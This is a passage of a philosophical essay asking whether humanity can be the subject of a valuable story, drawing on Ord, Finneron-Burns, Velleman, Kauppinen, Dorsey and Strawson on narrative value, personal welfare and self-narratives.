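# Whether humanity as a whole can be the subject of a valuable story

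## What does it mean to say that humanity has a story?

People often speak of human history as one long story with humanity as its main character. In this story, the species had its childhood in Africa, is still young, and may not live to adulthood. Popular writers on the future freely describe humanity this way. Some philosophers do too, to explain why human extinction would be bad beyond the deaths it would cause and the happiness it would prevent. Whether the story can explain this depends on what a valuable story requires of its subject, and on whether a species with a hundred billion dead members and no single mind can meet that requirement.

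Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risks (threats that could permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential), compares humanity to a person at a stage of life. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) sets out to view "the human story as a whole" and places present-day humanity in its infancy, since its descendants could have hundreds of millions of years on Earth and far longer beyond it. *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (Ord, 2020), an essay from later that year, describes humanity as an adolescent, because a typical species lasts about a million years and humans have existed for 200,000. Scaled to an eighty-year life, the essay's figures make humanity sixteen, while a lifespan of 500 million years would make it a baby of about twelve days. Humanity's stage of life therefore depends on how long we assume it will last.

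Other examples are more casual. In Salon (2023), a writer on the history of the idea of extinction imagines people of two centuries ago insisting that this could not be how "our story ends". *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen 2023) starts from Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if the story stopped soon. *The end of the traditional human era*, an opinion column in the Macau Daily Times, raises the prospect of a "final chapter of humanity" in which artificial intelligence and neural interfaces change human life beyond recognition, without humanity necessarily dying out. So even people who agree that humanity has a story disagree about what would count as its end.

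### Stories, tellings and roles

A simple example is the life of Ana, who opens a bakery at twenty-five, borrows too much and loses it. She spends ten years working for other bakers and learns to keep accounts. At forty she helps found a cooperative bakery, which does well because she recognises the mistakes that ruined her own. She dies at seventy, and her daughter speaks at the funeral.

A story is a series of events connected so that later ones bear on the meaning of earlier ones. Ana's life is a story in this sense because her bankruptcy turned out to be her training, which nobody could have known when it happened. A telling is someone's representation of a story, in which they choose where to begin, where to end and what to leave out. The daughter's speech is a telling that starts with the first bakery and skips a divorce. A former partner who lost his savings in the bankruptcy would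 start and end differently, and he might not say anything false either.

Historians face the same problem of selection at every scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History* describes a narrative as an account of how and why something came about, and treats selection as unavoidable in producing one. One historian of an uprising may focus on the participants' ideas of justice, another on their social networks, and another on a charismatic leader. These accounts can all be truthful and well supported, yet inconsistent with one another in important ways. Even the label is a choice. Some people call the events in Detroit in 1967 a riot, and others call them an uprising.

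Ord relies on the difference between a story and its telling when he remarks that very little of humanity's story has been told, because very little can be. Written records cover only about 5,000 of humanity's 200,000 years, or 2.5 per cent. Someone was the first person to set foot in Australia, about 70,000 years ago, and we will never know that person's name. If a story existed only where somebody told it, these unrecorded events would not be part of humanity's story.

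There are also four roles to distinguish. The protagonist is the one whose story it is, who persists through the events. The author is the one whose choices shape the events. The narrator tells them, and the beneficiary is the one for whom it is good that they went that way. Ana is the protagonist of her life and most of its author, though the bank that called in her loan also shaped what happened. Her daughter is the narrator. The beneficiaries include the members of the cooperative and perhaps Ana herself. These roles are easy to confuse because one person can fill several of them, but if Ana's father had made every decision for her, she would still be the protagonist and would hardly be the author.

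The author, protagonist and beneficiary of humanity's story can also differ. In theological history, God is the author and humanity the protagonist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reject this view because it makes God, rather than humans, the maker of history. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) thinks a civilization may be capable of moral action, since its members can coordinate on a large scale. But he finds it hard to imagine a civilization suffering while all its members are doing fine. Such a civilization could shape its own history without being able to benefit from it.

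What does it take to be a protagonist? People who think that not just anything can be one tend to ask for some or all of four things:

- unity over time, so that the one who fails at twenty-five is the one who succeeds at forty
- memory, so that the failure is still available to her later
- intentions, so that the events include things she was trying to do
- self-interpretation, meaning her own understanding of her past, present and aims as belonging together

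A person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. If Ana had severe amnesia, she would keep her unity over time but forget the first bakery. If she had a good memory but no interest in looking back, she would remember everything and interpret very little. The last two conditions underlie an objection to many attempts to find a meaning in history as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this objection legitimate. According to the objection, it makes sense to interpret a person's life because a person has and creates meanings, but there is no "super-agent" behind an event like the French Revolution.

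### Three claims

"Humanity has a story" can express three different claims, each of which adds a commitment.

The truth claim is that someone can tell a true story about humanity. Ord's account of the Agricultural Revolution is a typical example. Around 10,000 years ago, people in the Fertile Crescent began to plant wild wheat and barley. Farming cut the land needed to support each person by a factor of about a hundred, so large permanent settlements became possible. Some of the first cities had tens of thousands of inhabitants, while the largest foraging communities had perhaps hundreds. Planting a few wild grasses led to the beginning of the state, and connections of this kind make a series of events a story. The truth claim does not require history to follow a plan or pass through fixed stages, just as Ana's life could be a story without following a plan. It therefore does not depend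 on theories that history does so, such as Oswald Spengler's and Arnold Toynbee's, which fit the evidence poorly.

The value claim is that history is better for having a certain shape. On this view, history has narrative value, which comes from how the events in a life or history bear on one another and goes beyond the combined value of its moments. The philosopher David Velleman made the best-known case for such value in individual lives. History's narrative value could be impersonal, meaning that it could make the world better even if it weren't good for anyone in particular.

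The welfare claim is that the shape is good for humanity itself, roughly as Ana's recovery may have been good for Ana. People seem to have this claim in mind when they compare extinction to an early death. It implies the value claim only if we also assume that history is better when it goes well for humanity.

Someone can accept that a thing has a story without accepting that the story is valuable, or that it is good for its subject. Ottoman builders put up the old bridge at Mostar in the sixteenth century, shellfire destroyed it in 1993, and a reconstruction opened in 2004. That is a true story with the bridge as its subject. A person who thinks that only happiness matters can accept it and still deny that the sequence of ruin and rebuilding has any value of its own. Someone else may think that the sequence makes the world a little better, but hardly anyone thinks the rebuilding was good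 for the bridge.

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears. He thinks the wish for successors is reasonable as a personal and local concern, like the one that leads people to have children, and does not depend on a grand narrative of human existence. On this view, the value of humanity's story is no reason to want a later ending, but Lenman can still accept factual accounts of human history, such as what archaeologists say about wheat. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) argues that any view that counts other values alongside the welfare of future lives will face conflicts between those values and welfare that it cannot plausibly resolve. If so, the reasons to prevent extinction should come from welfare alone. Someone could accept this argument about reasons, though, and still think that a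 completed history is finer than a truncated one.

Knutzen accepts a version of the value claim but does not rely on the welfare claim. He thinks it would be good if humanity got further with long undertakings such as science, and that this good does not reduce to anyone's welfare. But he sees no need to treat humanity as a subject that counts morally in its own right. A runner can similarly want her team to win a relay without believing that the team is something over and above its members. This position leaves open how far the comparison with a single life should go. According to *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, a reply to Knutzen, the reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from his if the meaning of a shared history is analogous to the meaning of one life.

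In *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, the blogger philosophersbeard rejects the welfare claim. He argues that a species has no life projects and so no interest in its own persistence. Individuals, he says, have no interest in the species' persistence either. They care about their children and the institutions they hope will protect them.

Ord comes closest to the welfare claim, though he hedges. He concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent" and replies that no collective agent is fully coherent, yet people still talk of a company's interests or a country's priorities. But a company's interests may be only shorthand for those of its owners, staff and customers. If humanity's interests are shorthand too, then something is good for humanity only if it is good for people.

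### Which humanity?

The word "humanity" also means different things in the three claims. Finneron-Burns's *‘Humanity’* (2024) shows that writers on extinction use the word in several senses, often without saying which.

In the dictionary sense, "humanity" means all living human beings. Humanity in this sense ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies.

"Humanity" can also mean what she describes as something like a corporate entity, which lasts while its members come and go. Ord uses this sense when he says that cooperation allowed people to form something greater than themselves. So does the philosopher Johann Frick, who imagines human generations that follow one another with no knowledge that any earlier generation existed. Frick says that the species survives in this example, but much of what people mean by "humanity" does not. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which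 outlives its individual trees only if new ones keep growing.

Humanity can also mean a set of abilities, achievements and forms of flourishing, whoever has them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord, as Finneron-Burns quotes him, would extend the word to any new moral agents that humans create.

She tests these senses on four cases. In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. The Stupid Virus removes people's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language. In Hell on Earth, everyone alive is wretched. In the last case, people have uploaded their minds to computers, and these minds go on thinking, making discoveries and enjoying themselves after the last human body is gone. She ends up defending the definition "human bodies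 with reason, culture and flourishing".

| Case | All living humans | Abilities and flourishing in any bearer | Finneron-Burns's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Man Standing | humanity continues | humanity ends | humanity ends |
| Stupid Virus | humanity continues | humanity ends | humanity ends |
| Hell on Earth | humanity continues | humanity ends | humanity ends |
| Uploads | humanity ends | humanity continues | humanity ends |

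The corporate sense yields no verdict on these cases until someone says which losses the entity can survive.

She argues against the dictionary sense on the grounds that people who fear extinction would find the first three outcomes about as troubling as extinction itself. In arguing that human bodies are required, she draws on Bernard Williams, who distinguished between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Who does the science may not matter from the point of view of the cosmos, but it can still matter to humans because they feel kinship with their own kind.

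One objection to the first argument is that humanity might survive in Hell on Earth and lose only what made it valuable. She raises this possibility in discussing Frick, but still builds flourishing into the definition of humanity. Suppose Hell on Earth lasts three centuries and then people recover. Most people telling the human story would call those centuries its darkest chapter. But if humanity cannot exist without flourishing, it did not exist during them, and the recovery is a return from nonexistence. The definition could avoid this by counting only permanent losses of flourishing, but then whether humanity existed in a given century would depend on what happened afterwards.

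The truth claim requires the least of the word "humanity", though slightly more than the dictionary definition provides, because the people alive today did not reach Australia 70,000 years ago. A history of humanity is about successive generations of human beings. Ord counts them this way in his essay, including the hundred billion who came before, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote, and the generations still to be born. The claim does not require any entity to exist beyond these people.

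The claim that humanity's story is valuable usually relies on "humanity" in the sense of what humans can do and achieve, because these abilities and achievements grow or decay over history. How long the story can continue depends on whether they must belong to humans. Uploads would continue the story on Bostrom's definition, but on Finneron-Burns's it would already have ended.

The welfare claim needs the corporate sense, since there must be one thing that was young and could later be old. That thing must also be able to do well or badly, and persistence alone does not ensure this, as the bridge example shows. The senses are easy to confuse in a sentence like "extinction would cut humanity's story short." That sentence is plainly true of the succession of human beings, but it describes a misfortune for humanity, like a death in youth, only if there is a corporate subject to suffer it.

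Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity is something separate from the individuals who make it up, its good and theirs can conflict. Large cuts in meat, travel and household machines might lengthen humanity's life by reducing the risk from climate change, but the people who made the cuts would be worse off. In principle, the cuts could be deep enough to cause suffering, and she is not sure whether any value humanity has could outweigh that suffering.

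## Why would the order of events make a life better, and must the person be able to grasp it?

The welfare claim treats humanity's history like one person's life, which can go well or badly as a whole. To judge that comparison, we need to know why the order of events in a life would matter to the person living it, and what someone must be like for it to matter to them.

Suppose two people each live through five periods of equal length. One person's welfare, meaning how well things are going for them at the time, is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 across the periods, and the other's is 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Both lives add up to 15. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, describes a similar pair. The rising life starts with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The falling life starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a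 disastrous midlife and a miserable old age.

He guesses, without citing a survey, that most people would call the rising life better, but his argument requires only that this preference be reasonable. If the value of a life were simply its total, nobody who accepted that the totals were equal could have any reason to prefer either life.

### Adding up a life

On an additive view, the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare at its moments:

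W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The order of the numbers doesn't change their sum, so the two lives are equally good. Raibley, in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being*, calls the strict form of this view atomism. Atomists think that how well someone is doing at a moment depends only on what is happening at that moment, and that these momentary amounts determine the value of any longer stretch, whatever order they come in. Holists think that relations between different times also affect the value of the whole life or of the moments themselves.

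Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin in which one life has five twenty-year segments at well-being levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another has the same levels in reverse. If the falling life ended at 12 instead of 10, an additive theorist, who sums the levels, would have to rank it above the rising one. Velleman adds that on this view a bad childhood permanently lowers the maximum value a life can reach. Yet people who have read the first chapters of a biography do not think of its subject as already "fifteen years in the hole". An additive theorist can reply that fifteen bad years are a real loss even if readers do not see them that way.

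The simplest way to favour the rising life is to keep each period's welfare score and also count the order of the scores. Michael Slote thinks goods may count for more when they come later. If we weight the five periods by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the rising life scores 16 and the falling life 14. Joshua Glasgow thinks it is bad in itself to be worse off than you used to be. If we add half a point for each point of welfare gained from one period to the next, and subtract half a point for each point lost, the rising life scores 17 and the falling life 13.

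The weights are only for illustration, but the gain-and-loss rule has a strange result whatever the weight, because gains and losses along the way cancel out. A life of 1, 5, 2, 2, 5 also scores 17, despite a collapse in the middle. Glasgow could avoid this by counting losses more heavily than gains. Any such rule still uses only the numbers and their order, and Velleman thinks no rule of this kind can be right.

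### How later events change earlier ones

Velleman begins by arguing that success late in life isn't better merely because it comes late. Slote describes a politician who reaches high office after years of obscurity, and another who reaches the same office young and then loses it for good. Slote thinks the first is more fortunate. Velleman imagines one of these politicians knowing nothing about his life except that it will contain ten years of political success, which he can have in his thirties or in his fifties. He probably wouldn't mind which, but he would if we told him that the later decade would follow a slow climb and the earlier one would come just before a sudden fall.

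The climb in welfare does not explain everything either. Suppose that the politician's hard years end when he wins an election. In another version of his life, they end when he wins the lottery and retires young. If his welfare runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in both versions, any rule that uses only these numbers must give both the same score. But the election makes his years of work a good investment, while the lottery win makes them irrelevant to how well he ends up. Velleman thinks this difference can affect how good the life is for him.

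Velleman makes the same point with two marriages. In one life, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, and you immediately remarry happily. In the other, the troubled years lead to happiness with the same partner. You are equally well off on every day of both lives, but you regard the ten years as a dead loss if you divorced and as the foundation of your happiness if you stayed. Velleman thinks the life with the lasting marriage is better because its later happiness redeems the bad years rather than just following them. He would also count a failed marriage as better than a dead loss if it taught you how to make the next one work, so he is not recommending that everyone stay married.

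Someone might object that the life in which your first marriage succeeds is better only because you get what you wanted. Velleman replies by supposing that throughout those ten years you also wished, just as strongly, to start again with someone else, but never acted on it. Each ending then satisfies one old desire and frustrates the other. He still prefers the ending in which your efforts pay off, because you struggled to make the marriage work and only daydreamed about starting again.

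The same reasoning explains why people care about learning from misfortune. Ana, the baker, learned how to run a business from her bankruptcy. If a life's value were just the sum of its welfare at each moment, she could have answered any advice to learn from the bankruptcy with Velleman's line "No, I think I'll read a book instead", provided the book was equally instructive. The lesson is not worth more because it came from a disaster. A means adds nothing to the value of its end; if it did, we ought to pursue all our aims by the longest possible route. Velleman thinks that learning from the bankruptcy changes its meaning, by making it part of her progress.

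The bankruptcy remains as bad as it was at the time. Velleman distinguishes the welfare of a life from welfare at a moment, and holds that later events can alter only the first. If a man grew up in poverty and his hopes came true at forty, that did not make his childhood any better. Velleman also thinks a dying patient may reasonably decline a few more good weeks if an earlier death would make a better ending to her life. The best life story is therefore not always the longest, and if humanity had a life in this sense, its story could in principle go on too long.

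### Goals, projects and self-understanding

Velleman's examples leave open which turns in a life make it better. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, tries to give a general answer. Stories are about agents who make plans, he argues, so an event matters to someone's life story through its effect on their goals. He gives a formula for the narrative value of an event e:

NV(e) = contribution of e to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which the person deserves success

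The goals can be ones the person has at the time or forms later, so Ana's bankruptcy can contribute to a cooperative she hadn't yet thought of. Their value is objective, so someone who devotes a lifetime to counting blades of grass, and counts them very well, has not lived the best kind of story. People deserve success, in the non-moral sense used here, to the extent that they have used their abilities in pursuing it.

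In one of Kauppinen's examples, rain saves the rice crops of two people, one who has worked on the field day and night and one who has done hardly anything. Suppose that the rain contributes 0.5 to each person's goal, that having enough to eat is worth 10, and that desert is 0.9 for the hard worker and 0.1 for the idler. Multiplying these values makes the rain worth 4.5 to the hard worker's story and 0.5 to the idler's. I invented the numbers, as any user of the formula must, because Kauppinen admits that it comes with no procedure for assigning them.

 

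Kauppinen's view is additive, because it takes the value of a whole life to be the sum of the values of its events. It is not atomistic, because how much an event contributes and what the person deserves both depend on what happens at other times. On this view, the order of good and bad periods does not matter in itself. Suppose two people are in machines that feed them illusions, and one seems to live a life that gets better while the other seems to live a life that gets worse. They do equally well if the illusions are equally pleasant overall.

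Elizabeth Harman put a difficult case to Kauppinen. One gay man lives through a change from exclusion to acceptance, and another lives through the reverse. The first life still seems preferable, even though neither man did anything to bring the change about. Kauppinen speculates that the change towards acceptance is a success story for the gay community, and that people who identify with a group share in the value of its story. If so, a group's story can make its members' lives better. But this assumes that a community can succeed or fail in something like the way a person can, and it is disputed whether humanity can.

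Dorsey thinks an upward slope in a life is only a sign of something good. Suppose a weekend has a great party on Friday, a bad hangover on Saturday and a slight recovery on Sunday. Moving the hangover to Friday and the party to Sunday would make the weekend rise but hardly make it better. Dorsey also compares two American sportsmen. The football player John Riggins peaked at thirty-three, while Jack McKeon won baseball's World Series as a manager in his seventies. McKeon's life rises and Riggins's falls, but Dorsey sees this as no reason to prefer McKeon's, since each man succeeded at a long-term project. Such a project connects many events across a life, as the aim of becoming a great tennis player connects years of practice to a tournament win. Dorsey thinks we like the upward slope because lives that rise often contain a successful project of this kind.

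Dorsey then argues that we can accept all this and still measure a life's value by adding up its moments. Winning the Heisman Trophy, college football's highest award, is better for a player who has trained for years than for someone who wanders into the ceremony and wins by a fluke. If the training makes the win better at the moment it happens, the sum already includes the value of the story. On this view, the two marriage lives never had equal totals. The troubled years might be worth 1 each if the couple divorces and 2 each if the marriage lasts.

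Velleman would instead assign the difference to the value of the whole life, but both methods rank the lives in the same order. The other method lets later events change how well someone is doing today, so we may have to wait decades to find out how well that is. Velleman's does not, and Raibley observes that this makes it somewhat mysterious why welfare at a time and welfare over time should be so disconnected. The more important disagreement is with atomists, who deny that relations between different times matter at all.

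Connie Rosati, in the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good*, accepts that a good life takes more than good moments but doubts that the idea of a story helps to explain why. She argues that a pianist's success is good for her because she achieved something worthwhile or carried out a sensible plan for her life. Theories of welfare can already count that, even if we also say that the success gives meaning to her years of study. This is a serious objection to Kauppinen and Dorsey, who both explain narrative value through goals and projects. Kauppinen answers that theories of achievement assess each goal separately. Ana never achieved her goal of running the first bakery, so such a theory cannot explain how the attempt gained value from helping her reach a different goal fifteen years later. Kauppinen's account does therefore differ from theories of achievement, but by less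 than talk of life stories suggests.

Rosati proposes that people benefit from telling themselves stories about their lives. Several faithful accounts usually fit the same events, and by adopting one that makes sense of her failures, a person can keep her sense of worth and direction and go on seeing her life as her own. This would matter most when things have gone badly, though it offers little to people like Galen Strawson, who says that he does not see his life as a story. A reader named Sam objected in the comments that some victims of domestic abuse tell themselves that they want the relationship or deserve it. Such a story can make sense of a life while keeping the person in danger, so Rosati needs a test for which stories are beneficial that goes beyond whether they make the teller feel better.

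### Do our intuitions smuggle in extra welfare?

Fred Feldman, a hedonist who thinks a life's value is its total pleasure minus pain, has another explanation for the appeal of the rising life. Perhaps we fail to imagine two lives with equal totals. People whose lives improve usually enjoy noticing it, and people in decline usually suffer from knowing what they have lost. If we add this pleasure and pain to the final period, the lives we imagine might be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 5, 4, 3, 2, 0. Their totals are 16 and 14, so the rising life is better by simple addition.

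Feldman also suggests we may be admiring a kind of beauty in the rising life, which does the person no good. Ben Bradley, another hedonist, responds similarly to people who think James Dean's early death was better for him than decades of mediocre films would have been. According to Raibley, Bradley thinks they are confusing a better story with a better life.

The suggestion about extra pleasure is convincing when an example gives only numbers. It is hard to imagine someone who reaches 5 after a lifetime of climbing and takes no pleasure in getting there, and harder still to remember that the 5 already includes that pleasure. Dorsey tries to remove the extra welfare by imagining a version of O. J. Simpson, the football star who ended up in prison. This Simpson hates prison but never minds having once been better off. Dorsey still thinks the fall matters to the quality of his life. A reviewer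 told Dorsey the example was far-fetched, and intuitions about such an unusual man are not strong evidence.

The same reply applies to Velleman's marriage example. He specifies that you regard the ten years as a dead loss in one life and as a foundation in the other. Regarding ten years as a dead loss usually hurts, so we may again be imagining unequal totals, and a better test would leave these attitudes out.

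In *Better Life Stories Make Better Lives*, Kauppinen comes closer to such a test in a reply to the philosopher Amy Berg. Berg compares Andy, who spends his life in and around a dockworkers' union, with Crystal, who moves from social work to making coffee to selling cars. She thinks Crystal's life can be just as good because it has the adventure and novelty that Andy's lacks. Kauppinen objects that we can't see what coherence contributes when the two lives also differ in other goods.

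Kauppinen instead compares two versions of Crystal, who have the same jobs and do them equally well. The first Crystal's social work helps her understand her customers in the café and judge when to press for a sale. The second Crystal's jobs have no effect on one another, but natural talent lets her do them just as well. He thinks the first Crystal has the better life. A hedonist can still answer that the two are equally well off if they feel the same at every moment. That disagreement is about whether anything except experience can be good for a person, and examples about the order of events will not settle it.

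### The cow

Velleman argues that a cow cannot have a good or bad life as a whole. He starts from the idea that what is good for a creature depends on its point of view. People live through one moment at a time, but they can also consider their lives as a whole, so they have both momentary and lifetime welfare. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so although it can enjoy today's grass, it cannot care whether it has good days both this week and next.

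To draw a conclusion about welfare from this, he needs a principle. He proposes that nothing is intrinsically good for a subject who lacks "the bare capacity, the equipment, to care about something under some conditions or other". We can write it this way:

*If S lacks the capacity to care about X under any conditions, then X is not intrinsically good for S.*

The principle applies only to things that are good in themselves. A worming tablet can be good for a cow as a means to feeling well, even if the cow doesn't care about tablets. The principle also requires only that S be able to care about X, not that S actually does. Being able to care about X does not make it good for S, because people can care about worthless things. In a note, Velleman also rules out conditions that would turn the cow into something other than a cow.

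A cow cannot care about sequences of moments, so no sequence is intrinsically good for it. Even adding up its good days requires a further judgement about how they combine, and nothing in the cow's point of view supports counting two good days as twice as good as one rather than some other amount. A cow can be well off at noon and badly off at one o'clock, but there is no fact about how well its life went as a whole. Velleman concludes that death cannot harm a cow, because a dead cow is not badly off at any moment and it had no interest in its life as a whole for death to damage.

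This is hard to accept. Suppose a vet performs a painful operation on a calf so that it can live comfortably for ten years. Velleman can say that the pain is bad for the calf today and that the comfort will be good for it on each later day, but he cannot say that the operation is worth it for the calf, because that would require comparing one sequence of days with another.

Kauppinen takes a milder view of animals. He sees no reason to think that a dog is better off with an unhappy puppyhood and a joyous adulthood than with the reverse, provided that the sum of satisfactions is the same. His view allows the sum to matter. Velleman considers a similar compromise, on which a creature must be able to care about its separate goods but need not be able to care about their combination. He rejects it because judgements about the separate goods and about their combination are both judgements about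 what is good for the creature, and he sees no ground for applying the requirement to one and not the other. The vet's decision seems a good enough reason to look for such a ground.

### Infants, dementia and unknown achievements

A newborn baby presumably cannot think of itself as lasting through time either. If "capacity" means what the baby can do now, then the baby is in the cow's position, and dying at two months does not harm it. We could avoid this conclusion by counting growing up among the conditions under which the baby would care. A baby can grow up without becoming a different kind of creature, whereas a cow that made plans for its old age would arguably no longer be a cow. But the baby's good would then depend on a point of view it does not yet have, while Velleman's argument about the cow relied on the one the cow actually has.

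Suppose a retired teacher has advanced dementia and lives from moment to moment. If she must have the capacity now, then nothing that happens today can affect the value of her life as a whole. If it is enough that she once had it, then it may still matter to her life whether the school she founded survives. Velleman probably has to accept that a past capacity is enough, because he leaves open that events after a person's death can affect the value of their life, and the dead have no capacities. Kauppinen can explain the case more easily. On his view, if a goal succeeds after someone's death, the benefit belongs to the years in which they worked for it, so the teacher needs no capacity now. Raibley reports a stricter test from Dorsey's other work, on which something is good for a person at a time only if the person endorses it then. On that test, the school's survival could benefit the teacher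 today only if she still endorsed it.

People also contribute to achievements that they never understand. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner took material from a cowpox sore on the hand of a milkmaid, Sarah Nelmes, and used it to protect a boy against smallpox. Nelmes had caught cowpox from a cow called Blossom. Jenner's method led to the vaccines that had rid the world of smallpox by 1980. Nelmes could have cared about the end of smallpox if someone had explained it to her, so Velleman's principle allows that it was good for her, but not that it was good for Blossom. On Kauppinen's formula, though, it added almost nothing to Nelmes's life, because she was not trying to prevent smallpox and her abilities had little to do with the result. It added a great deal to Jenner's life, and would have done so even if he had never learned that the method worked. To gain the benefit Rosati describes,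 Jenner would have to know of his success and make it part of the story he told himself.

Under Velleman's principle, the eradication of smallpox can be intrinsically good for humanity, as distinct from the people it saved, only if humanity itself can care about it. Billions of people can care about it, but that may not mean humanity can, just as a farmer's ability to care about a herd's future does not give the herd that ability. The principle does not restrict impersonal value, which need not be good for anyone.

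The accounts also require different things of a protagonist:

| Account | Source of the value | What the subject must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Additive hedonism (Feldman, Bradley) | Pleasure minus pain, added up over moments | Feel pleasure and pain |
| Improvement (Glasgow) | Gains in welfare over time | Do better or worse at different times |
| Velleman | Later events that change the meaning of earlier ones | Think of itself as lasting through time and care about its life as a whole |
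| Kauppinen | Events that advance worthwhile goals and reward the use of one's abilities | Form long-term goals and act on them |
| Dorsey | Events that belong to successful long-term projects | Pursue a project that connects events across a life |
| Rosati | Stories about one's own life that support self-worth and direction | Reflect on its life and tell itself a story about it |

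## What if people do not live their lives as stories?

Rosati thinks people can benefit from telling themselves stories about their lives. Other philosophers think people need such stories to live well or to be persons in the full sense. If they are right, humanity could be the protagonist of a valuable story only if it understood its own history as a story. If they are wrong, humanity may not need to understand anything about itself, but then it is less clear why a story would be worth having.

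### Why a life might need a story

Alasdair MacIntyre gave the best-known version of this view in *After Virtue* (1981). In the part that appears in *Enacted Narratives, Intelligibility and Narrative Embedding* (2020), he begins with what it takes to understand an action. Suppose we see Ana copying figures into a notebook at midnight. She may be learning to keep accounts or checking whether her employer cheats her. To find out which, we need to know something about her history and the bakery's. MacIntyre thinks all action is historical in this way, and that we understand other people through narratives because we live out narratives ourselves. "Stories are lived before they are told", he writes, except in fiction. He is replying to Louis Mink's claim that stories are told and not lived.

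MacIntyre also thinks that a good life has the unity of a quest. To ask what is good for me is to ask how I can best live out that unity and complete it. The quest is for the good itself, so part of living a good life is finding out what a good life is.

Marya Schechtman argues that people constitute themselves as persons only by forming a self-narrative, an understanding of their lives as the story of one continuing person. Ana's self-narrative must meet two constraints. Under the articulation constraint, she must be able to explain parts of it when there is reason to, such as why she now refuses to borrow money. Under the reality constraint, it must fit the basic facts about the world, so a man's vivid but false belief that he led the French army at Waterloo does not make the battle part of his life.

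### Strawson's objections

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson distinguishes two claims and rejects both. The psychological Narrativity thesis is that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories. The ethical Narrativity thesis is that they need to do so in order to live well or be full persons. Someone can accept one thesis and reject the other. Jean-Paul Sartre, for example, thought that people turn everything that happens to them into stories and deceive themselves by doing so.

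Strawson's argument relies on a difference in how people experience themselves. Diachronic people naturally think of their present self as something that existed in the distant past and will exist in the distant future. Episodic people don't, although they know they are the same human beings they were as children. Henry James wrote of one of his early books that he could claim only "a shy fourth cousinship" with its author. Strawson thinks the Diachronic outlook is the norm, but he is Episodic himself. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush towards him, but has no sense that it happened to the self he is now. He also has no sense of his life as a narrative and no interest in what he has made of it.

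Strawson thinks that a Narrative person must look for form in her life, and perhaps see it as fitting some familiar kind of story. A Diachronic person need not do this, because she can feel that an embarrassing party ten years ago happened to her without fitting it into any larger pattern. It isn't enough that a biographer could make a story out of someone's life, since Strawson agrees that dogs and horses can be the subjects of excellent biographies. Planning isn't enough either. If making coffee counts as a narrative because you have to do things in the right order, then the psychological thesis is true but trivial.

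Strawson challenges the ethical thesis with examples of people who lived well without a Narrative outlook. He counts Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan among the Episodic. Montaigne complained of a terrible memory but thought he was better at friendship than at anything else. According to Strawson, people show friendship in how they behave now, which doesn't require remembering much of their shared past. The past can also shape people who never think about it, as years of practice shape a pianist's playing even after she has forgotten the sessions.

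Strawson also thinks that telling your own story usually does harm. Each time people consciously recall an event, their memory of it changes, so he infers that those who keep retelling their lives drift away from the truth, even without vanity. For example, John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, testified at the Watergate hearings about their conversations. Tapes found later showed that Dean was right about each man's basic position but wrong about what they had said in particular conversations.

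### Replies to Strawson

The charge that life stories distort is weaker than it looks. Strawson concedes that people can tell stories about themselves without falsifying anything, and Schechtman's reality constraint rules out stories that are badly false. Dean's testimony suggests that a story can be right about what mattered even if some details are wrong. Avoiding stories doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If Ana had never gone back over her bankruptcy, she might still believe that the bank was entirely to blame. Strawson would need evidence that people who tell their life stories understand themselves worse than people who don't, and research on how recall alters memories does not provide that comparison.

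A narrativist can also say that everyone has a self-narrative, including people who deny it, because most of it is unconscious. Strawson calls this a stand-off. But if nothing anyone said or did could count against the psychological thesis, it would no longer be an empirical claim. If the thesis means only that people's pasts shape how they see the present, Strawson already agrees.

A more modest reply is that even people absorbed in the present may rely on a sense that their lives extend beyond it. Suppose Ana skips a meeting with her accountant to walk in the woods. Part of her pleasure is relief at what she has put off, which a cow in the same woods would not feel. This reply is plausible, but someone can sense that their life extends beyond the present without seeing it as a story.

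How common are Episodic people? Lukić (2024) thinks there are very few exceptions to narrativism, and that Strawson limits the narrativist view of identity without offering a valid alternative. Hyvärinen, in *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, readily identifies with the Episodic person and agrees that scholars have overstated many claims about narrative selves. Strawson accuses narrativists of generalising from their own temperaments, but his own evidence comes from introspection, his friends and family, and what writers have said about themselves. This could not show that most people are like him.

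But his argument doesn't need most people to be like him. The ethical thesis is that a self-narrative is essential to living well, so a few people who live well without one are enough to refute it, and it is hard to believe that there are none. Thinking about your life in narrative terms could still make it better, other things being equal. *Lifetime Well-Being*, a student thesis, defends this weaker claim and does not require people to fit everything that happens to them into one overarching story.

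### Why things happen in novels and in lives

Peter Lamarque, a philosopher of literature, objects to narrativism on different grounds. *Lamarque*, Fischer's German review of his book *The Opacity of Narrative*, quotes his definition of a narrative: a representation of at least two connected events from a point of view. A narrative in this sense is a telling of events, so the speech at Ana's funeral is one but her life is not. Someone who uses "story" for the events themselves can accept this as a difference in vocabulary.

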